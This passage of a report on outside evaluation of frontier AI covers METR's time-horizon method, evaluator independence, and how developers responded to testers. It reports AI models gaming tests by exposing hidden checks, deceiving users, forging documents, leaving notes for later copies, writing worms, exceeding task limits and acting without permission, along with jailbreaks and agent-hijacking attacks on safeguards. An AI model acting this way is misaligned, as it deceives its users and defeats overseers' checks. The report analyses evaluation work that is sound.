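| How far auditors' readings fell below the repeat readings | 0.30 standard deviations | Gap smaller by 0.21 standard deviations |
| Actual pollution about six months after the last audits | – | 0.21 standard deviations lower |
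| Pollutant readings actually within the legal limit | 57% | 2.7 points higher, which could be chance |

Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new terms. This suggests that the new incentives changed their behaviour rather than simply attracting more honest auditors.

The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so pollution fell even though the number of readings within the limit barely rose. Accurate reports put these plants at the most risk, since the regulator mostly reserved closure warnings and power cuts for extreme violations. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

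The trial suggests that written conflict-of-interest policies and good intentions protect AI evaluators' independence less than an arrangement in which clients can't choose their evaluator. Gujarat's auditors had rules too, but many still filed false readings when clients could replace them. There is no evidence that Apollo has done anything similar, and it charges a proper price for its work.

METR's refusal of fees does not solve this problem either, because developers still choose whether to work with METR. The researchers tested all parts of the reform together, so they could not say how much each contributed. They argued that central payment alone would probably have failed, since plants could still have chosen lenient auditors. The same objection applies to a common fund for AI assessments if each company picks its own assessor.

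Random assignment would be difficult to copy. Plants in Gujarat had to submit an audit by law. An AI developer assigned a strict evaluator could refuse access, unless a law required outside evaluation and perhaps licensed the evaluators. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, and they specialise, so random assignment might send experts on biological weapons to assess a hacking risk.

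Repeat checks would transfer more easily. A second team could rerun part of an evaluation on the same model, and the first team would work more carefully if it expected this. But rerunning a test cannot show whether it was the right test or how to interpret the results, such as whether to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure. The effect on plants also depended on a regulator that could punish them, and the researchers warned that their results might not apply in other sectors.

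### Rules for reporting results

An honest measurement can still mislead people if the evaluator describes it badly. METR (2025) explained its approach using a study in which experienced software developers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. The result was awkward for METR because its own research had found that AI could do increasingly long tasks. Many of its researchers also thought AI was advancing quickly and worried that humanity was unprepared to handle highly capable systems safely.

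METR considered leading with the finding that developers had overestimated how much AI helped them. The evidence for that was stronger, and METR expected it to hold in more settings. It instead put the slowdown in the title of the main chart, because the slowdown was a real measured effect and, if METR was wrong about AI's abilities, playing it down would have spread the mistake. METR also put as much context as it could into the chart's title and subtitle, because it expected many people to see only the chart.

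This caution comes partly from how METR's time horizon trend was received. Many readers took it as a claim about all tasks, although METR was confident only about software tasks that a computer can score. The limits were in the paper, but METR later wished it had stated them more clearly in places such as the blog post. It now tries to write an accurate version of its findings at every length, from one sentence to a full report, because it expects others to write a worse one if it doesn't. It also tries not to chase clicks, and it avoids building tests it considers meaningless but likely to provoke strong emotions.

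These standards are harder to meet when evaluators work with developers. In its four-company pilot, METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered weak or marginal. No company could have put this kind of pressure on METR over the slowdown study, which needed nobody's permission. METR cited the freedom to publish such results as a key benefit of being an independent nonprofit.

Apollo Research also commits itself to truthful and accurate communication and invites peer review. It is more open about wanting to shape policy, and says that its proposals should be justifiable and follow from its research. It starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, and staff have to make a case for sharing more. That makes sense for research that could help someone build a dangerous system, but it also means that readers see only a selection of Apollo's work.

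### Where METR stops short of advocacy

METR sees a place for communication shaped by advocacy, but it generally puts accuracy and rigour first, "even when that means giving up opportunities to have more influence." It still takes part in policy debates. It suggested priorities for the US government's AI Action Plan in March 2025 and has commented on several proposed federal rules and guidelines. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about incidents involving AI agents and how to anticipate them better.

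Some of METR's positions are contentious. In 2023 it explained why it found frontier safety policies promising. In January 2025 it argued that testing models before release was inadequate for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous while a company is still using it internally. METR also holds that the world needs ways to verify what developers are doing, and independent institutions that can analyse the evidence. It wants this scrutiny across the industry but leaves decisions about releasing particular models to others.

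METR therefore advocates on oversight but not on releases. This position can reasonably be defended because METR's requests are mostly about who gets to see the evidence, and a weather service can ask for more weather stations without telling anyone whether to evacuate. But outside assessment takes developers' time and exposes their secrets, so someone who thinks the risks are small could fairly oppose it. METR would also gain access and importance if its view prevailed. In Pielke's terms, this is issue advocacy on a narrow question, and it does little harm as long as METR argues openly and doesn't let its position affect its measurements.

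### Cover for developers, or advocates for worried donors

Some people suspect evaluators of making developers look safer than they are. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, lists building confidence in safety claims as one use of third-party assessment. Naming a respected evaluator in an announcement helps a company reassure the public, even if the evaluator examined only a small part of the risk.

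METR's closeness to the companies adds to the concern. METR (2025) reported that it was still helping companies develop their frontier safety policies, and that its staff had contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. An organisation may find it hard to criticise a policy it helped write. The American testing centre has a similar difficulty because it both sets standards and checks models. In finance, US law restricts the other services that auditors and credit rating agencies can provide to the firms they assess.

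METR best supports its credibility by publishing unwelcome findings. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing these findings shows that METR does more than endorse its partners. METR has also said repeatedly that its work is not an audit or formal oversight, but these disclaimers are less effective because a company can mention METR's involvement without repeating them.

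In a harsher version of the complaint, some commenters on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued that Epoch had helped OpenAI build dangerous systems sooner by giving it a good measure of progress to aim for. Another commenter replied that informing the world about AI's abilities was probably worth some acceleration. Epoch takes no position on whether AI progress is good, and it accepts that its projects may speed AI up or slow it down. This policy is consistent, but it is little comfort to a mathematician who contributed problems in the hope of warning people about dangerous AI.

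The opposite suspicion is that evaluators are advocates whose donors already fear AI. Their funding gives this some basis. Epoch AI lists amounts for roughly $50 million of the donations it has received, and about $48 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, which has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. METR has a broader group of supporters, but they include Longview Philanthropy and donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both concerned with the same risks. METR's own mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes.

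As evidence of impartiality, METR can cite the slowdown study, which gave people who think AI is overrated support for their view, and its reassuring verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch can cite the disagreements among its staff. According to Epoch AI, one of its co-founders left to start Apollo Research, which studies the dangers of AI, and another left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which aims to automate people's work.

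These replies are fairly convincing about the accuracy of individual results but weaker on the choice of what to study. Donors who worry about losing control of AI will tend to fund research on that danger, and may leave other harms, or the benefits of releasing a model, to someone else. A government that relied only on these evaluators could get accurate answers to a narrow set of questions.

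## Published capability measurements and who uses them

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, is probably the most widely quoted measurement of frontier models. Forecasters, journalists and officials all use it, partly because people who know nothing about AI benchmarks can understand a figure in hours. They also often misread it, and recent models are so capable that METR struggles to calculate it.

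### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure based on how long tasks take people. METR chose this because AI agents at the time struggled more with long sequences of actions than with any single step. The time a task took people strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

METR begins by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on each task. The people it hires have about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For times of 40 and 90 minutes, the geometric mean is 60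 minutes. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task.

METR next connects the model to software that gives it tools, adjusts this setup on a small practice set, and runs the model six times on each task. Reviewers look for cheating and check that the model did not simply run out of tokens. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

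Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. Using the logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to 20. The curve has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

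The numbers in the following example are invented. A model makes 30 attempts at tasks of each length.

| Time a skilled person needs | Successes in 30 attempts | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 28 | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 24 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 15 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 20% |
| 15 hours | 2 | 6% |

The best fit has b close to 0.69, so the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The odds are even at one hour, so the 50% horizon is one hour. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which the model reaches when the task length is halved twice, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

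tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%.

The two horizons are not fully independent, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and b. Improvement on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower a model's 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on short tasks.

### The figures from 2025 to 2026

METR calculates an error range by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks and refitting the curve. These ranges used to extend about a factor of two in each direction, but they have widened as models have approached the limits of the test. In METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors could not say whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The range for the next version, Opus 4.6, was even wider. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes this to the shortage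 of very long tasks.

The table also includes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The range for that version comes from Tokenfeed. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, citing The Information.

| Model | METR's figure appeared | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
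|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | roughly a factor of two either way, as was usual then |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure | 5 to 40 hours |
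| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about one working week | – |

These figures don't all come from the same test. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and accepted a slight change in what it was measuring. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results, and in November it added much longer tasks.

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, but that figure is now out of date. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. For the November 2026 update, Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with just over threefold at the original rate.

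On the original trend, models would be able to complete a month of human work, or 167 hours, by 2030. If the best models had a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and it doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach 167 hours by the middle of 2027. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer scale up one kind of training so quickly, but the November figures show no slowdown yet.

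### Common misreadings

A 12-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, though many people think it means a model can work alone for that long. When a model succeeds at a task, it is typically several times faster than a person.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task, and someone whose model has failed several times may gain nothing by trying again.

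The figures for software tasks do not apply to every kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and using a computer screen. Even in software, human time may not predict success. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with whether a model could do it.

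An eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace an employee for a day. METR's human testers start each task without background knowledge, so they are more like new freelancers than people who have worked on the project for years. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that are hard to score. Some work is worth handing to a model only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

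Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. That doubling time was already out of date, and doubling a model's time horizon does not make it twice as good. A model with twice the horizon might need human help half as often, but its remaining failures could be more complicated and take longer to fix.

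### Where the measurement breaks down

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Tokenfeed reports that only five of the 228 tasks were in the longest range when METR tested Mythos Preview. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to create because timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Instead, METR often has to guess how long people would take, which makes the results less certain. In April 2026, journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

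Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in these estimates, and no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the difference between individual people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be distorted if METR used stronger experts on harder tasks, because it would then have underestimated the length of those tasks. Outsiders cannot check this without more of METR's data.

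Equal multiples of human time don't always represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This might explain some of the earlier growth in time horizons, but probably not the fast growth since mid-2025, when the best models' horizons were already longer than 30 minutes.

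Cheating can change a result far more than any of these problems. Suppose the model in the invented example also cheated to pass 12 of its 30 attempts at four-hour tasks and 12 of its 30 at 15-hour tasks. METR's standard method counts these attempts as failures, so the horizon stays at one hour. Counting them as successes raises it to about six and a half hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. The model sometimes submitted unfinished work to reveal hidden tests (eWEEK, 2026). Prompts, task wording and the surrounding software can all affect how often a model cheats. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do.

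The time horizon is better evidence about the speed of progress than about any particular model. It is useful to a forecaster estimating a growth rate, but less useful to a developer or official deciding whether one model has crossed a threshold, because even a small change in method can move the result by several hours.

### METR's November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR published new results for tasks relevant to AI research and development. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concluded that these capabilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take people much longer than those in the original set, and some are more open-ended. METR mostly estimated how long the tasks would take people instead of measuring it, so a time horizon of one working week depends heavily on those estimates.

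The open-ended tasks test work that a computer cannot easily check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

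Models are improving at this kind of work, though. METR rated the designs by Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". But METR's update includes few tasks of this kind, and their scores depend on the opinions of the people grading them. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify." A reader could use the update to argue that AI research will soon be automated or that it won't be for years, depending on how much of that research a computer can check.

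METR is also trying to measure directly how much AI speeds up researchers. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result comes from a small trial of the method on a single task, and it compares two AI models rather than work with and without AI. But the method avoids a weakness of the time horizon, because METR does not need to know how long the task would take an unaided expert.

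### Epoch AI's index and its check on Anthropic's claim

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* instead measures general progress by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Because some benchmarks are harder than others, Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. It can then compare two models even if they were not tested on exactly the same benchmarks. A point on the index means less to most people than an hour of work, but Epoch can add harder benchmarks without paying anyone to spend a week on each task.

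Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra 167 to 164. Someone worried about AI automating its own development might reasonably give the software score more weight than the overall ranking.

A high score on the index does not guarantee good practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Epoch AI has also found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that the acceleration might not apply to work that is harder to check.

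In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's April claim that Mythos Preview represented a leap in hacking ability, which was the company's reason for restricting the model. Epoch found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model brought a practical gain in finding flaws.

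The review helped outsiders judge the claim that the model was too dangerous to sell widely, which could have been partly marketing because it also makes the model sound impressive. The finding gives some support for caution about attackers using the model to exploit flaws they already know about, but less for the hope that it would help defenders find many more flaws. The review appeared about two months after Anthropic restricted the model, so it could not have influenced that decision. It also relied on public evidence, much of which depended on what Anthropic and its partners chose to disclose.

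### Who uses the measurements

Developers include outside measurements in their own safety documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, contains a summary of METR's evaluation. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version (METR, 2026). METR judged the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Its main evidence for the comparison with Fable 5.1 was a task that involved training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, along with information from Anthropic. It did not rely on a time horizon for that comparison.

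METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, so Anthropic had time to respond. But the result was mostly reassuring and gave Anthropic little reason to change its plans.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on work assigned by its employees than on METR's tasks, which were easier to do and to check. OpenAI thus publicly acknowledged the limits of an impressive benchmark result, but the report does not show that it changed how it releases or uses its models.

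The measurements have changed forecasters' minds. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. By March, after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecast much too low. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week means 40 hours, it had already reached Cotra's upper figure by November.

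The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, made a bigger change to its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said AI capable of replacing a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. They named METR's assessment of faster progress at Anthropic as the biggest reason for the change, and used the new forecast to call for a pause or substantial slowdown in frontier development.

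A forecast can depend as much on assumptions as on METR's data. The METR author who listed the time horizon's limitations pointed out that the AI Futures model was very sensitive to its assumption about how much the growth of time horizons would speed up. Changing that assumption could move the predicted arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argued that such forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. Naam used data OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

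Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat the time horizon as a forecast of office work, and METR also advises against that use. It is weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks badly. Employees' tasks depend on background knowledge that METR deliberately leaves out, and some may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam acknowledges. Naam also had to convert scores on Epoch's index into time horizons, which adds another source of error.

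The press has made METR's measurements familiar well beyond the AI industry. Coast FM described the tech world as waiting eagerly for updates to a single graph. Reports now often explain the graph's limits too. For example, Newsroom America's article on the November update covered the failures on open-ended tasks as prominently as the continuing growth. But it also gave the doubling time in the original chart as four months, when METR's first estimate was about seven, so readers could easily have missed how much progress had sped up.

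Governments have also seen the chart. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. METR's testimony to the US Senate was about METR's other work, as was the British committee's failed request for the unredacted November assessment.

None of these cases shows a developer delaying or restricting a release because of a time horizon. Establishing that kind of influence would require a company to say that the result changed its decision, or to publish records showing that it changed its plans after seeing the result. A citation alone may mean only that the figure supported something the company or government already intended to say.

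Anthropic's threshold for dramatically faster AI progress concerns how quickly capabilities improve, while METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used METR's internal assessment, not its time horizon chart, to argue that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. To estimate a speed-up from a time horizon, METR would need to know how long researchers spend writing prompts, waiting for models and checking the models' work. Most of that data belongs to the companies, although METR said in 2025 that its capability research would feed directly into companies' risk management.

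## What developers change after outside testing

Published measurements have changed forecasts more visibly than they have changed developers' plans. The effects of private testing are better documented, because developers sometimes list outside testers' findings and their own responses. Most of the recorded changes are better tests and repaired safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic restricted one model and OpenAI shelved another, but it is unclear whether outside evaluators influenced either decision.

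### METR's 17 recommendations on gpt-oss

The most complete record concerns gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. OpenAI cannot withdraw such a model or add safeguards later, so before release it had to judge whether a version it had retrained for misuse reached "High", the level below "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers saw a draft of the research paper and had an hour to question its authors.

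METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI's rules limited the recommendations to tests and elicitation that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, though an earlier version of the rules had also invited ideas for mitigations. METR suggested one mitigation, as a low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it. The recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and to its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that later concluded the model had not reached High.

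Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a faulty score on that test could decide whether a model counted as High. One version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. It also trained gpt-oss-120b on procedures with deliberate errors, to better measure what the model could do, and added a similar test built from procedures that are not available online. The retrained model still scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA.

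OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's own tally comes to eight.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Mitigations | – | 0 of 1 |

The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which OpenAI listed as done and METR called partly addressed. METR was lenient on another request. It had asked for charts showing how scores rise with more computing effort in both biology and hacking, and it counted the request as met even though it found them for only one test.

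OpenAI first told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results, possible threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the criteria again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Fixing thresholds before a test can stop a company from changing them after it sees the results, but only OpenAI could check that it hadn't changed these. METR suggested that developers could show each new set of thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests that use them.

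This unresolved request matters more than most of those OpenAI accepted, because better tests make a score more accurate but don't commit the company to acting on it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026. It was doing so because a new model had come close to the Critical threshold for hacking, not because of METR's request from the year before.

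The three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered urgent, and gave reasons for refusing the other three urgent ones. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI answered that this would leave a major gap and wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Another recommendation was to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from doing it on the rest.

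SecureBio also tested the retrained model and found that it generally did better on biology tasks than DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model available for comparison. The comparison was uneven because nobody had retrained DeepSeek's model in the same way, but taken alone, the result suggests the release would give attackers a better model than they could already download. OpenAI responded to this finding, the least convenient from outside testing, by running its own comparison with two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and concluded that they had caught up. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests on OpenAI's own test rather than an independent one.

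The reviewers changed how OpenAI tested the model and described the tests. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that the reviewers affected whether or when OpenAI released the model.

### Flaws found and fixed in 2025

In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and a computer on someone's behalf. CAISI had studied the system before launch, but this test was of the version already on sale. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new flaws that, under some conditions, would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's security measures made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed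 the flaws within one business day.

Outsiders found something new and told OpenAI, which fixed it almost at once. This is about as clear as evidence of influence gets. But the decision was easy, because the fix closed an obvious hole and did not require OpenAI to give up a launch or withdraw a product.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI began earlier, in May, and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its rules, and some to further train the classifiers that screen conversations for harmful content. OpenAI does not say how long these fixes took.

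OpenAI also reports UK AISI's opinion that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests, took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off account bans for it, so some of the flaws it found would have been much harder for a real attacker to discover.

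Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its classifiers, including some planned for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes flaws that the testers found before and after release. Anthropic patched a group of flaws that let false statements in a conversation get harmful content past the classifiers. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. That redesign is the largest change to a safeguard in either company's account. Anthropic was still using the results of one recent attack to make improvements when it published. It doesn't say how long any of the repairs took.

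The institutes have confirmed these accounts only in general terms. Both companies published on 12 September 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute welcomed the posts the same day, directing readers to them for examples. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) followed 13 days later. It credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" and also referred readers to the companies for details. Government bodies would be unlikely to endorse an invented story, but their endorsement does not show how serious the flaws were or how well the repairs worked. Even small facts are hard to settle. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the ChatGPT Agent flaws were useless, while OpenAI attributed that belief to CAISI.

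It also matters who checks the fix. UK AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model with strong hacking skills, and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, UK AISI could not properly test that version. In 2025 the institute had attacked each improved safeguard in turn, but this time the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the final fix.

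### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, in case its own staff had missed something. Apollo found that this version used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. When users questioned the model about what it had done, it sometimes kept up the deception. It also forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo thought all of these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It still advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally."

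Anthropic printed this advice in its system card and replied that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen. It said much of the behaviour arose because the early version obeyed harmful system prompts (the instructions that Anthropic or a business customer gives a model at the start of a conversation). Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests, and never used a prompt asking it to be a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic therefore considered the absolute level of risk uncertain, but called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning".

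While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only set of training examples with harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the only cause, and it changed the model's training in several ways before release. Anthropic reported that the released model very rarely followed harmful system prompts.

Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo had explicitly advised against deploying an early version, and Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had tested. Apollo does not deserve all the credit for the fix, however. Anthropic says it had seen the problem independently, and a company that finds its model helping people buy stolen identities would probably fix that without outside advice.

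The repair also lacks an outside check, because Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believed, based mainly on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. Rerunning Apollo's tests would have shown whether the new training had worked on the measure that prompted the warning.

### Two models held back in 2026

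In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, limiting access to users it chose through a programme called Project Glasswing. An outside evaluator who had prompted such a costly decision would have had real influence, but METR and Epoch AI published their findings on the model only afterwards.

An evaluator could plausibly have warned Anthropic privately before April, since Anthropic had given government testers access to its systems at various stages of development. But Anthropic also tests its models for hacking skills itself and could have decided on the restriction alone. The public record does not favour either explanation strongly enough to credit the restriction to outside testing.

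OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is more clearly linked to internal testing than to outside testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but dropped the plan after researchers raised concerns during internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

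OpenAI was under other pressures too. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. These events may have made OpenAI more cautious about a borderline result, but Jain's explanation is based on the tests.

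Outside evaluators had already looked for similar problems in GPT-6 Astra. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* summarises UK AISI's finding that the model sometimes exceeded a task's limits even when the instructions made them explicit. In a minority of cases, it carried out simulated attacks on the software supply chain. Apollo's results were mixed, though the model falsified much less data than GPT-5.6 Sol had. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, then held back the model's successor because it did worse on OpenAI's own tests.

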